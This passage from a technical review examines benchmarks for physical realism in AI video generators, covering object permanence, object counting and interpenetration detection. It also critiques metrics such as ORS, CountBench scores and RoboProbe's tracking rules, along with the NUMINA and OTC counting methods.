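The revisions changed the ranking of six image-to-video models. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, and P-Video fell from fourth to last. Four of the 15 pairs of models changed order (a Kendall's tau of 0.46, where 1 means identical rankings). Each model had generated four complete sets of videos, and rankings from different sets agreed closely, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes. The new prompts raised every model's score except Wan 2.2's, and cleaning the references lowered every score, Wan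 2.2's the most. The new formula alone did not change the ranking.

A Physics-IQ score therefore depends on the prompt, the set of references and the type of input as well as the generator. In *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026), one fine-tuned model scored 36.0 on the revised benchmark with ordinary prompts and 43.6 with expanded ones, which moved it from below a Wan model's 38.4 to above it. The test date also matters, since Rädsch and colleagues found that Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025. A gap of a few points between two models from different papers is not good evidence that either is better at physics. A large gap is more informative. The best fine-tuned model in *World Models Need a Physical Registry* reached 45.1, which is probably real progress from 29.5, even allowing for the revisions.

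### When the camera looks away

Physics-IQ uses fixed cameras, so it can't test what happens to an object when the camera turns away from it. *Memobench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 360 reference clips in which the camera leaves an object while something is happening to it and later returns. The object should look different when it reappears, so a generator can't succeed by redrawing what it last showed.

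The team rendered 196 of the clips in a game engine. In these, a person or robot may walk along a path while the observer makes a U-turn. The other 164 clips are footage of processes such as a candle burning, ink spreading in water or foam settling. The generators received the first frame and a text prompt, and seven of the ten also received a camera path or a sequence of actions.

Annotators marked when the target had completely left each reference clip and when it had fully returned. The Object Reappearance Score (ORS) covers the frames after the return. For each one, a program called SAM-3 searches for the target from a text description and gives a confidence between 0 and 1:

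$$\text{ORS} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k}{N}$$

SAM-3 finds the target in $k$ of the $N$ frames after the return, with confidences $p_1$ to $p_k$. The score is the average confidence over all $N$ frames, counting zero for each frame in which SAM-3 finds nothing. A score of 0.4 could mean a clear object in half the frames or a doubtful one in all of them.

The score also depends on the wording of the description. In a check on 30 clips, adding "a photo of" before the object's name cut the average for one model, LingBot-World, from 0.462 to 0.168. ORS is therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging how close any of them is to perfect.

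For the second part of the assessment, a language model writes 24 yes-or-no questions about each scene, six each on following instructions, consistency, memory and physics. The team drops questions that the automatic judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gets wrong on the reference clip, and questions that don't penalise clips for known faults. Human reviewers check the rest, and Gemini then answers them for each generated clip.

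| Model | ORS (0–1) | Camera control (0–100) | Memory questions (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanWorldPlay | 0.582 | 69.9 | 55.6 |
| LingBot-World | 0.381 | 37.4 | 42.1 |
| LTX-Video | 0.330 | 17.1 | 57.0 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.328 | 29.8 | 36.8 |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 0.294 | 65.2 | 29.6 |
| FantasyWorld | 0.276 | 27.2 | 37.1 |
| HunyuanGameCraft | 0.266 | 54.2 | 48.4 |
| CogVideoX | 0.251 | 12.0 | 42.7 |
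| Open-SoRA | 0.182 | 16.8 | 48.3 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 0.157 | 17.3 | 36.5 |

LTX-Video has the best score on the memory questions and the third-best ORS, but it barely moves the camera. The object never leaves the picture, so these clips don't test memory. On 80 clips in which the camera should turn by at least 90 degrees, Stable Virtual Camera followed the path better than the other models tested, but its ORS was 0.012. It reached the right viewpoint but almost never showed the object there, which is not very surprising because its developers trained it on static scenes. HunyuanWorldPlay is the only model near the top of all three columns.

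The memory scores should be read with some caution. Chen and colleagues report that Gemini's answers matched people's 92.9% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, but they checked this only on the reference clips, in which nothing goes wrong. The check doesn't show that Gemini notices faults in generated clips, which vision-language models often missed in Physion-Eval. The filtering also removed some of the most relevant questions. In two published examples, it dropped the questions about whether the subject reappeared in a position consistent with its earlier movement. One question it kept was whether a character's walk is continuous "even off-focus", which is hard to judge when the video doesn't show the character.

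### Absent, altered or unchanged

An object can fail to return, return as something else, or return in its old state. MemoBench counts these failures for one model, LingBot-World, and a clip can have more than one of them.

| Failure | Rendered clips (of 196) | Filmed clips (of 164) |
|---|---|---|
| The object does not return | 85 | 15 |
| It returns as something else | 49 | 83 |
| It returns in its old state | 5 | 2 |

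If the count covers every clip, the object failed to return in about 43% of the rendered scenes and 9% of the filmed ones. In the rendered scenes, the camera turns further and the object stays out of view longer, which may explain much of this difference. The most common failure in the filmed scenes was that the object changed identity, which happened in about half the clips.

Objects rarely returned in their old state in LingBot-World's videos, which is surprising for a test built around hidden change. This doesn't show that the model usually updated them correctly, because nobody can judge the state of a missing object, and a wrong new state is hard to distinguish from a wrong object. If a lump of salt should come back half dissolved but a white lump of another shape appears, the error could be labeled as either a wrong state or a wrong object.

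ORS reliably detects only the first of these failures. SAM-3 may find "a candle" whether it is the right candle, a different one or the same one at its original height. MemoBench separately measures object identity by comparing the returned object with the first frame. But a candle that has correctly burned down looks less like the first frame than one that hasn't changed, so this measure can give the unchanged candle a higher score. Detecting that an object is still in its old state requires the reference clip or a question written for that scene.

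All the pixel comparisons with the reference got worse after the object returned. For example, LingBot-World's signal-to-noise ratio fell from 18.0 to 12.7 decibels. Some of that loss would happen anyway, because a generated clip tends to diverge from its reference over time. A comparison with clips of the same length in which the object stays in view would show how much of the loss comes from the disappearance.

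### Memory over longer clips

MemoBench's generated clips last about five seconds. *MBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that extend a video from text and six that respond to actions, using clips of about 25 seconds. Longer clips give errors more time to build up, as with the drift in Genie 4.

MBench has 1,040 cases based on real footage, but most of its measures compare a generated clip with its own earlier frames instead of a recorded outcome. This avoids penalising a generator for choosing a different but reasonable continuation. To prevent models from scoring well by keeping everything in view, the team calculates

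$$M = \frac{2SC}{S + C}$$

where $C$ is the share of clips in which the memory challenge took place and $S$ is the average consistency in those clips. A model that is 90% consistent but creates the challenge in only 20% of clips gets 0.33. A model that is 60% consistent and creates it in 90% of clips gets 0.72.

The results show a trade-off between preserving a scene and letting it change. HY-WorldPlay, which led MemoBench, where it is listed under a longer name, scored 52.5 out of 100 for preserving people's identity, the highest of the six action-controlled models. But it scored only 49.5 for whether a process continued out of view. Yume-1.5 scored 97.9 for the hidden process and 17.4 for identity. According to Zhang and colleagues, HY-WorldPlay tends to freeze the scene. A frozen scene matches its own earlier frames almost perfectly, but comparing it with a recorded outcome would immediately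 show that it had stopped changing.

The safeguard also has a gap, because the team checked only the text-driven models to see whether the challenge took place. They assumed that the commanded camera movement forces the object out of view in the other models. Yet the paper reports that some action-controlled models respond late or ignore part of a command, so some of their clips may have earned consistency scores even though the object never left view.

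### When the event never takes place

In *Execution Before Memory*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that many supposed memory failures happen before memory is tested. If the prompt describes someone opening a box but the lid stays shut, the clip doesn't show whether the generator kept track of the contents.

The test has 43 cases, each with three five-second shots. The first shot sets up the scene, the second hides it, and the third should reveal the result. With a small Wan model, the setup was usually right and the second shot never showed the result, but in 41 of the 43 cases the container never opened. In 38 of those, a hand entered the frame but didn't open it. Of the other two clips, one showed an empty or blocked view and the other was correct.

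The researchers then had a vision-language model examine each failed ending, and rewrote the instruction for the last shot to state the missing action. The number of clips in which the box never opened fell from 41 to 20, and the number of correct clips rose from 1 to 13. In another 10, the box opened but held the wrong contents. Prompts therefore matter a great deal, but the 13 correct clips aren't evidence of memory, because the new prompts could name the contents. When the researchers withheld the answer and kept the best of five attempts, 28 boxes stayed shut and 2 clips were correct.

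The same problem occurs in other tests. In a sample of 40 clips from WRBench, where the camera has to leave a scene and come back, 22 failed the check for a completed return. In 30 cases from MBench, the camera usually did come back, but often the object it returned to hadn't changed when it should have, such as a piece of candy that should have been broken.

The objection applies to some generators more than others. MiniMax H3, working in one continuous 15-second take, opened the container in 40 of the 43 cases but revealed the wrong state in 24, so a closed lid doesn't explain those errors. A wrong state could still come from an earlier mistake, and in one case H3 had put the wrong object in the tin. An automatic judge labeled all 43 cases, and nobody checked its labels against human judgments.

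For events that happen entirely off screen, the distinction between forgetting a change and never making it is harder to apply than Jin and colleagues suggest, because a generated clip consists only of what it shows. If the prompt has the candy break off screen and the candy comes back whole, the generator may have ignored the instruction or failed to retain it, and the video looks the same either way. The two are easier to separate if the candy breaks in view before the camera turns away. If it then comes back whole, the generator has failed to keep the new state.

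### The limits of a reference video

Comparing a generated video with a recording of the real outcome can reveal omissions that a viewer would miss. A clip of an intact candle on a table looks fine until someone sees from the recording that the candle should have burned down. But a recording shows only one outcome, and several may be correct.

Suppose a ball hits a peg and is equally likely to bounce left or right. If both real takes go left, a generator that sends the ball right scores almost nothing for motion, although its physics is correct. If one real take goes left and the other goes right, they hardly overlap, so the ceiling in the revised Physics-IQ formula is close to zero and a generator can get full marks for very little overlap with the reference. One extra take is enough to estimate the average variation across 66 scenarios, but not to show how many ways a particular scene can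 end. Filming each scene many times and comparing the generated clip with its closest match would help, but it would cost much more.

A clip can also match most of the reference and miss the event, as the pixel scores in WROP showed. Motion maps have the same weakness, and can score a generator that loses an object above one that keeps it. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and out the other side, and is visible for the same distance before and after. A generator that loses the ball behind the screen still covers half of the real track, so its spatial IoU is 0.5. A generator that brings the ball back out but draws its whole path half a ball's width too low gets an IoU of only 0.33, because the overlap is half a ball's width tall and the combined area is one and a half widths tall.

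For testing permanence, it is better to use the recording to decide what to look for than to measure each generated clip's overall similarity to it. A tester can note from the recording that one red ball should come out on the right, and roughly when. A person or a program can then check whether each clip shows a ball, whether it is red and whether there is only one, without penalising a path that is slightly too low.

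## Counting objects in generated videos

A clip can show the wrong number of objects from the start, or the number can change during the clip. Counting tests mostly use text-to-video, where only a word in the prompt, such as "five", sets the number. But in the pool-break scene and in Wynn's experiment with dolls, the viewer sees the right number before anything happens.

### Human counts in 2025

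Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) set an early baseline in *Can You Count to Nine?* with the test T2VCountBench. They gave 165 prompts to each of ten models from 2024 and 2025, including Sora, Kling and Wan2.1. The prompts described people, natural things such as butterflies, or manufactured objects such as trucks, and specified one, three, five, seven or nine of them. Five students counted the objects in the clips, most of which lasted about four seconds.

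The best model, Pika 2.2, showed the right number of objects in 50% of its clips, and the worst, Mochi-1, in 25%. Accuracy fell steeply as the requested number rose.

| Objects requested | Lowest accuracy | Average of ten models | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 91% | 97% (Mochi-1) |
| 3 | 21% | 46% | 61% (Pika 2.2, Wan2.1) |
| 5 | 3% | 27% | 58% (Pika 2.2) |
| 7 | 0% | 17% | 30% (Hailuo) |
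| 9 | 0% | 7% | 18% (Hailuo) |

One prompt in five asked for a single object, which hardly tests counting. Without those prompts, Pika's score drops to about 40%.

The scoring was also lenient, because a clip passed if at least one student reported the requested number. Suppose a clip shows the wrong number of objects, and each of five students has a 5% chance of miscounting and reporting the requested number. If their mistakes are independent, the clip has a 23% chance of passing. The true accuracy may be even lower than the figures in the table.

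A video generator can produce realistic objects but the wrong number of them. Mochi-1 had the least accurate counts, but the students judged 93% of its objects genuine and recognisable.

The team also tried prompts in which the scene changes, for example from a house to a city street, and found little effect on most models. This is weak evidence, because each setting had only 15 clips per model. Hailuo's rise from 47% to 53% when the scene moved from a home to nature is a difference of one clip. Wan2.1 did twice as well with rotating objects as with no motion instruction (67% against 33%), but a gap that large would appear about one time in seven if motion made no difference.

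Splitting the objects into smaller groups did not reliably help either. Instead of asking for seven fishermen, the team asked for a group of three and one of four, and some prompts placed one group on the left and the other on the right. This may be because the model has to get both counts right. The average model gets three objects right 46% of the time and would probably get four right a little over a third of the time. If those chances are independent, it would get both right about 16% of the time, which is no better than when asked for seven.

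T2VCountBench records one number per clip, so it can't measure whether the count changes during the clip. In one of Hailuo's clips, a runner suddenly appears halfway through. A student could reasonably report the number of runners before or after that moment, and under the lenient rule the clip might pass with either answer.

### Counting in every frame

Measuring drift requires a count for every frame, which is too much work to do by hand. *When Numbers Speak* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates the counting in a test called CountBench. Its 210 prompts specify one to eight objects of up to three kinds, such as three cyclists and three mountain goats. A program called Grounding DINO counts each kind in every frame by finding the objects that match a word and drawing a box around each.

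Suppose a clip has $F$ frames and the prompt names $K$ kinds of object. $N_k$ is the number requested of kind $k$, and $\hat n_{k,f}$ is the number that the detector finds in frame $f$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Count accuracy is

$$\text{CountAcc} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\hat n_{k,f}=N_k]$$

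and temporal consistency compares each frame with the next:

$$\text{TC} = \frac{1}{F-1}\sum_{f=1}^{F-1}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\hat n_{k,f}=\hat n_{k,f+1}]$$

Here are three possible ten-frame clips for a prompt that asks for five objects.

| Objects in each frame | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 5 5 5 5 5 6 6 6 6 | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| 5 6 5 6 5 6 5 6 5 5 | 0.6 | 0.11 |
| 6 6 6 6 6 6 6 6 6 6 | 0 | 1 |

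The first two clips each show five objects in six of the ten frames, so they get the same accuracy. The third shows the same wrong number of objects in every frame.

The consistency score depends on how often the number changes, not on how long an error lasts. CountBench clips have 81 frames, so there are 80 comparisons between consecutive frames. If a pedestrian vanishes halfway through and never returns, only one comparison fails, and the clip scores 98.75%. A clip can therefore score high despite an error that would ruin a driving simulation. *WorldJen* (2026) describes a related weakness in older scores that compare the appearance of neighbouring frames. Modern generators all get about 0.97 to 0.99 on them.

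A score well below 98% means the detected count changes many times in a typical clip. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the smallest Wan model scored 85.3%, or about 12 changes per clip for each kind of object. Objects rarely vanish and return that often in a few seconds, so the detector probably causes many of these changes by losing an object and finding it again.

Ma and colleagues added a stricter measure, the share of clips in which the count is right in all 81 frames. This measure catches the vanished pedestrian, but a single detector error can make a perfect clip fail. If the detector miscounted 1% of frames at random, only 44% of perfect clips would pass.

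An earlier test, *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), used a different detector and measured only whether the number of objects stayed the same during a clip. Four models scored between 71% (CogVideoX-1.5) and 76% (Kling 1.6), too close to rank with about 70 prompts. The team attributed the failures to objects merging, duplicating or disappearing, especially when they moved a lot or interacted.

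### When the detector miscounts

CountBench's accuracy rule comes from *T2V-CompBench* (2024), which compared the detector's scores with those of three human raters on 90 clips. They agreed only moderately, with a Spearman correlation of 0.54. Different scales may explain part of the disagreement, since people rated each clip from 1 to 5 while the detector's scoring had no partial credit for nearly correct counts.

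In the same comparison, scores from CLIP, a program that rates how well a picture matches a text, had a correlation of only 0.08 with the human ratings for number. Both CountBench papers report rising CLIP scores alongside their better counts, but a higher CLIP score is almost no evidence that the number is right.

Crowding is one source of error. *Open-World Object Counting in Videos* (2025) reports that Grounding DINO does not work well on scenes with many similar, overlapping objects. It is reliable enough for up to ten objects according to *EdiVal-Agent* (2025), and CountBench only goes up to eight objects. But *EdiVal-Agent* assessed it on still images, and in video even three objects can overlap when they move.

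Occlusion can lower a correct clip's score even if the detector works perfectly. Suppose three cats chase each other through a house, and one runs behind another for 20 of the 81 frames. The detector finds two cats in those frames, so accuracy drops to 75%, although no cat has vanished. Consistency stays at 97.5% because the count changes only twice. Partial overlap can also cause errors in programs that count boxes. *T2V-CompBench* discards heavily overlapping boxes as duplicates, which can remove a real cat that is half hidden. A generator can avoid both problems by keeping the cats side by side in plain view.

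Objects can also leave the view as the camera moves. *CountVideoBench* (2026), which tests how well vision-language models count, uses animated clips in which the camera moves over a fixed set of cubes or spheres. At least one object leaves the view in 83% of the clips, and a clip may have no frame that shows every object. Many frames in these clips would be wrong under CountBench's rule.

Some detection errors depend on where an object is. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) placed generated objects at random points in photographs of streets. Grounding DINO consistently missed objects in certain areas, which varied by scene and prompt. An object that crosses such an area in a video would seem to disappear and come back.

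*ShelfOcc* (2025) found that prompting Grounding DINO for one kind of object at a time can produce high-confidence boxes for objects that aren't there, while prompting for all kinds at once makes it miss many objects. CountBench uses a separate query for each kind, so it risks counting objects that aren't in the video.

Following each object through the clip would solve some of these problems, since a cat that comes out from behind another would keep its identity. But trackers make their own mistakes. In one example from *IDTCount* (2026), the detector missed every straw, so the tracker had nothing to follow. In another, one person left, a different person entered, and the program gave both the same identity. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) points out that a tracker that only follows objects from the first frame can never register one that appears later, so the program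 has to keep searching for new objects during the clip.

The number of objects in a video can change without anything being wrong. *Extended Field of View Analysis for VideoGAN-based Trajectory Generation* (2026) found that new road users appeared in about half of the real traffic scenes and about half of the generated ones. *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* (2026) counts an appearance as a fault only if it happens after the start of the clip, away from the edge of the picture, and where the previous frame showed no matching subject. This rule allows a car to drive into view, but it would wrongly count a man stepping out from behind a parked bus for the first time as a fault.

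Running the CountBench detector on filmed clips with a known number of objects would show how many of the recorded errors come from the detector rather than the generator. Until that is done, the scores are more useful for comparing versions of one generator on the same prompts than as failure rates.

### Why the number is hard to control

Part of the difficulty is how models handle number words. Sun and colleagues examined which parts of the picture respond to each word of the prompt in a small Wan model. The response to nouns, verbs and adjectives was strong and concentrated in compact areas, while the response to number words was weak and spread out. This makes sense because "three" describes the whole scene, whereas "cat" describes something at a particular place. Compression adds to the problem because each patch in Wan covers 16 by 16 pixels, so two birds in the distance can share a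 patch.

Ma and colleagues add an explanation based on timing. They estimated the number of objects from the attention patterns during denoising, and also tried to add or remove one object at different steps. They measured the effect as how often the final count moved in the intended direction minus how often it moved in the opposite direction.

The edits had the largest net effect before step 5 of 50, but the estimates were most accurate at step 10, when edits made little difference. If a prompt asks for five boats, an edit at step 3 can still add one, but nobody can yet tell whether the clip will have four or five. By step 10 the boats are distinct, but their number is nearly fixed. This fits Li and colleagues' observation that the basketball's position settles early.

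The exact steps depend on the method. Sun and colleagues got better results by reading the attention at step 20 than at earlier steps, and slightly better results still at step 40. In both studies, the number becomes readable only after the layout has largely settled.

Timing explains why a wrong number is hard to correct during generation, but not why it is wrong. The random noise at the start and the weak response to number words are more likely causes, and the noise is probably the smaller factor. Sun and colleagues made five clips per prompt with the small Wan model and kept the one with the best count accuracy, which raised the score only from 42.3% to 45.5%. If each clip had an independent 42% chance of being right, at least one of the five would be right 94% of the time, so the same prompts must be failing repeatedly.

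### NUMINA: reading the layout and starting again

Sun and colleagues get around the timing problem by generating the clip twice. Their method, NUMINA, needs no extra training:

1. The generator runs to step 20 and stops.
2. The program looks through the attention heads, which are parallel units that each connect patches in a different way. It picks the head whose map separates objects most clearly and, for each noun, the head that responds to it most strongly.
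3. It divides the first map into regions and keeps those that overlap enough with the area for the noun. If the prompt asks for three cats and two regions remain, one cat is missing.
4. It corrects this rough layout. To remove an object it erases the smallest region. To add one it copies the smallest region, or draws a circle if there is nothing to copy, and places it near the others without overlapping them. It also keeps the new region in a similar place from frame to frame.
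5. The generator starts again, this time with the corrected layout as a guide. The program strengthens the link between the word "cat" and the new region, and suppresses it in any region that it erased. This guidance is strongest in the early steps, when the layout can still change.

These are the scores that the team reported, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
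|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 42.3 | 49.7 | 81.2 | 83.4 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 47.8 | 52.7 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 53.6 | 59.1 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 40.2 | 44.4 | 78.1 | 80.2 |

The gain was largest when the task was moderately hard. For three objects, the smallest Wan model's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 60.7%. For eight, it nearly doubled but reached only 20.7%.

Adding missing objects raised the smallest model's accuracy by 5.4 points, and removing extra ones raised it by only 1.5. The team concludes that the model mainly leaves objects out. A detector that misses half-hidden objects would exaggerate how often this happens.

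NUMINA can also create errors. For a prompt with three parrots, the attention concentrated on their heads, and the program treated heads and bodies as separate objects, a mistake that carried over into the finished clip.

### Count Once, Carry Through: fixing one frame first

Ma and colleagues avoid the timing problem differently. Their method, OTC ("Observe, Think, Carry"), finishes a single frame, corrects the number of objects in it, and only then makes the video. It doesn't require training either.

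**Observe.** The generator starts several versions of the first frame, each from different noise. Partway through, the program estimates how many objects each version contains and picks the one whose count is closest to the requested number. The generator then completes that frame. The program locates the objects in it by adding some noise back, running the network once and reading the attention patterns.

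**Think.** If the count is wrong, the program makes one change at a time. It can remove an extra object, copy an existing one at a size that suits the perspective, or generate a new one from noise. It regenerates only the affected area, then recounts the whole frame. If the error has shrunk, it keeps the change. Otherwise, it undoes the change and tries another.

**Carry.** The corrected frame becomes the start of the video. A correct first frame doesn't guarantee that its objects survive, so the program strengthens its influence on the later frames during the first 30% of the denoising steps. At each of these steps, the network predicts the direction from noise to video under three conditions, and the program combines them:

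$$\hat v = v(\varnothing \mid \tilde a) + \Lambda\,[v(\varnothing \mid a) - v(\varnothing \mid \tilde a)] + s\,[v(c \mid a) - v(\varnothing \mid a)]$$

Here $a$ is the clean first frame, $\tilde a$ is the same frame with noise added, $c$ is the prompt and $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt. The first bracket isolates the clean frame's contribution, and the second isolates the prompt's. The weight $s$ sets the strength of the prompt. The weight $\Lambda$ is larger for patches that attend to an object in the first frame than for patches that attend to the background, so the boats receive stronger guidance than the sea. If a later patch responds to the word "boat" but corresponds to open water in the first frame, the program weakens that response to prevent an extra boat.

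In effect, this turns text-to-video into image-to-video. The first two stages deal with the starting number, and the third deals with drift.

### How much the scores improved

Ma and colleagues tested OTC on CountBench with three Wan models and MiniMax H3, and reran NUMINA for comparison. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: NUMINA | Accuracy: OTC | Consistency: original | Consistency: NUMINA | Consistency: OTC |
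|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 41.1 | 42.2 | 45.7 | 85.3 | 83.7 | 90.8 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 45.2 | 45.9 | 51.9 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 54.3 | 58.6 | 63.7 | 84.3 | 88.3 | 90.9 |
| MiniMax H3 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 41.9 | 63.8 | 72.8 | 75.6 |

On average, OTC raised accuracy by 9.0 points and consistency by 6.6. Even at the highest accuracy, 63.7%, more than a third of the counts were wrong.

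MiniMax H3 contributes a lot to the average. Without it, the gains are 6.9 and 4.9 points. The team also ran a compressed version of H3 that takes only 12 denoising steps, so its low scores are weak evidence of how the full model performs. Having a program rewrite the prompt in more detail raised H3's accuracy from 26.7% to 38.2%, and OTC's lead over that simple remedy is 3.7 points.

NUMINA did much worse in this comparison than in its own paper. Its gain shrank from 7.4 points to 1.1 on the smallest Wan model and from 4.9 to 0.7 on the 5B model, although the team used the official code and default settings. Chance may explain some of this, since with one clip for each of 210 prompts, the standard error of a score can be as large as 3.5 points. The team also chose OTC's settings using a separate set of 40 trial prompts, but didn't tune NUMINA's. OTC's gains could shrink too when another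 group reruns it.

OTC's gain also depends on the prompts. On 100 counting prompts from *T2V-CompBench*, OTC raised the smallest Wan model's score from 58.2% to 73.2%, a gain three times as large as on CountBench. Sun and colleagues describe the *T2V-CompBench* prompts as formulaic, which may make miscounts easier to correct.

To find out which parts of OTC improve accuracy, Ma and colleagues tested the smallest Wan model with some of them switched off. Starting from a fixed, uncorrected first frame lowered accuracy slightly, from 41.1% to 39.9%. Choosing the best of several starting frames raised it to 45.3%, and the editing and extra guidance together added another 0.4 points. Most of the improvement on this model therefore came from choosing a good starting frame. The larger models gained more overall, but the team did not publish the same breakdown for them.

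One variant clearly shows that the two failures are separate. Instead of using the Carry guidance, it made later frames reuse stored features of the first frame. The number of objects stayed stable within clips but was often wrong. Consistency rose to 96.6%, the highest of any version, while accuracy fell to 39.7%, below that of the original model.

Results for the original Wan models suggest the same thing. Accuracy rises with model size, from 41.1% to 54.3%, while consistency stays between 84% and 87%. Larger models seem more likely to start with the right number of objects, but they don't seem to keep the count more stable, though flicker in the detector could hide an improvement in stability.

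OTC costs little time. On the trial prompts it took 233 seconds per clip, against 225 for the original model and 413 for NUMINA.

The method's main restriction is that the first frame has to contain every object. If a prompt asks for three swans and a fourth that flies in later, the method can't account for the fourth. CountBench couldn't score the result either, because it compares every frame with the same number.

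## Automatic detection of vanishing objects and interpenetration

Detecting swaps and interpenetration requires following each object from frame to frame, because counting objects reveals neither fault. Detecting interpenetration also requires knowing the shape and position of both bodies. A computer simulation already contains all this information, so these faults are easiest to detect there.

### When the shapes are known

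*WorldAgent* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a written prompt into a simulated three-dimensional scene. A language model builds the scene in Blender, runs the physics simulation and repairs whatever fails a series of checks. Each body is a mesh, a surface made of small triangles, and the program has exact coordinates for every corner, or vertex.

To measure how deeply body $a$ has sunk into body $b$, the program first finds the triangles of the two meshes that cross. For each vertex $v$ of the crossing triangles on $a$, it finds the nearest point on the surface of $b$, written $\pi_b(v)$, and the direction $n_b(v)$ that points straight out of the surface there. The depth is

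$$d_{a\to b}=\max_{v}\left[-\left(v-\pi_b(v)\right)\cdot n_b(v)\right]_+$$

where $[x]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero, so that vertices outside $b$ add nothing. Suppose the corner of a box lies 2 centimetres below the surface of a tabletop. The step from the nearest point on the surface to the corner is 2 centimetres straight down, and the outward direction is straight up. Their product is −2 centimetres, which gives a depth of 2 centimetres.

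The program measures the deepest penetration between any two bodies in 24 frames spread over the animation, and expresses it as a percentage of the scene's diagonal. In a room with a diagonal of 8 metres, a box that sinks 2 cm into another body scores 0.25. The score doesn't depend on the camera, so it stays the same if a lamp hides the overlap from view, though a person watching the video couldn't detect the overlap.

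Even with perfect geometry, the score can be misleading. The same sunken box in a forest 200 metres across scores only 0.01. In a ten-second animation, the 24 frames are about 0.4 seconds apart, so a fast ball can pass through a wall between two of them. Thin walls are also a problem, because no point inside a wall 1 centimetre thick can be more than half a centimetre from its surface. A ball that passes all the way through a fixed wall can therefore score lower than a boulder that has settled 1 centimetre into the ground.

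On 13 prompts, WorldAgent had an average penetration score of 0.061, against 0.115 for the best of four rival systems using the same language model. This is not very surprising, since WorldAgent reduces nearly the same quantity that the score measures. The team also ran the prompts through two video generators, Wan 2.2 and MiniMax H3, but couldn't compute a penetration score for them because generated videos have no meshes. A program has to estimate the geometry from the pixels instead.

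### RoboProbe and its clips

*RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) makes such estimates for generated videos of robots, which engineers use to preview the results of a robot's actions. In this image-to-video test, five generators made 761 clips, each from a prompt and the first frame of a real recording. Three of the generators specialise in physical scenes such as robot work, and two are general. The team added 130 of the real recordings for comparison.

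Two annotators labelled each generated clip independently and then discussed their disagreements. Before the discussion, they agreed well on persistence (Cohen's kappa of 0.86) and less well on solidity (0.67). Two of RoboProbe's five tests cover these properties. The other three check for objects that move before anything touches them, robot parts that bend, and objects that change shape.

### Tracking one object

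The persistence test follows the object the robot is supposed to move, such as an apple. On every third frame, Grounding DINO, the detector from the counting tests, proposes up to 12 boxes, and another program keeps the three whose contents look most like the apple in the first frame. A third program traces the outline inside each box. RoboProbe then links outlines from nearby frames into tracks if they look alike and lie close together. A track can continue across a gap of up to six frames, so the apple can pass briefly behind the robot's arm without ending the track.

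The program looks for three events in these tracks:

- Duplication means that one frame contains two apple-like outlines of similar size that don't overlap.
- Pop-in means that a new apple-like track starts partway through the clip while the original apple is still there. The new track has to start at least one apple's width away, and the two have to coexist for at least six frames.
- Vanishing means that a stable track ends at least six frames before the clip does, away from the edge of the picture, and no other track continues it.

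For each of the three events, the program ranks the clip against all the others in the test. The highest rank is the tracking score $T$.

Since the tracker follows only one kind of object, the method adds a vision-language model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It receives 16 frames spread evenly over the clip and estimates the probability $a$ that any object in the scene appeared from nowhere or duplicated. The final score is

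$$V=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\rho(a)+\rho(T)\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the clip's rank among all the clips, from 0 to 1. A clip that ranks at 0.98 on tracking and 0.40 with Gemini would score 0.69.

In this combination, only the tracker checks for vanishing, and it follows only the object that the robot handles. If a mug at the back of the table disappears while the robot lifts an apple, neither part of the method has a rule for it. The vanishing rule also doesn't check whether something is covering the object, so the track may end the same way when the robot shuts an apple in a drawer as when the apple dissolves in plain view.

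The test clips would hardly reveal either weakness, because few of them show an object vanishing. Yang and colleagues reviewed 163 persistence failures, and an object vanished in only 4 of them. The results therefore show how well RoboProbe detects extra objects but provide almost no evidence of how well it detects missing ones.

### Rebuilding the scene to find overlaps

To detect interpenetration, the program has to estimate depth. Suppose a robot is putting a block into an open bin. A vision-language model picks out the two objects, and other programs outline them throughout the clip. A reconstruction program called MoSE3 then estimates the 3D position of each visible point on both objects. It works from an enlarged crop because the gap between the block and the bin wall may be only a few pixels wide.

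Next, the program fits simple surfaces to the bin, such as flat sides and a flat top. For a cup, it fits a cylinder. An open bin has no top, so a vision-language model labels each fitted surface as solid or open, and the program deletes the open ones. This leaves what the paper calls free edges, such as the rim of the bin. The block may enter only by clearing a free edge.

To detect a block passing through the wall of an opaque bin, the program relies on what the wall hides, which is more stable than estimated depth. When a robot lifts a block over the near wall and lowers it into the bin, the wall hides the block from the bottom up, so the lowest visible part stays level with or above the rim in the picture. When the robot pushes the block straight through the wall instead, the wall starts to hide the block while part of it is still visible below the rim. The program therefore draws a line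 from the camera through the block's lowest visible point and finds where the line meets the wall. If that point on the wall is below the rim while the wall is gradually hiding the block, the program marks a pass-through.

A glass wall doesn't hide what is behind it, so the program uses depth instead. It marks a pass-through if at least half of the block's points are clearly in front of the glass, at least half are later at the glass or behind it, and the block never cleared an edge of the glass in between.

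**Embedding.** A block that is stuck in a wall has points on both sides of it. For each frame $t$, the program calculates the share of the block's points on each side:

$$f_t^{\pm}=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\,\left|\left\{x\in X_t : \pm d(x)>\tau\ell\right\}\right|$$

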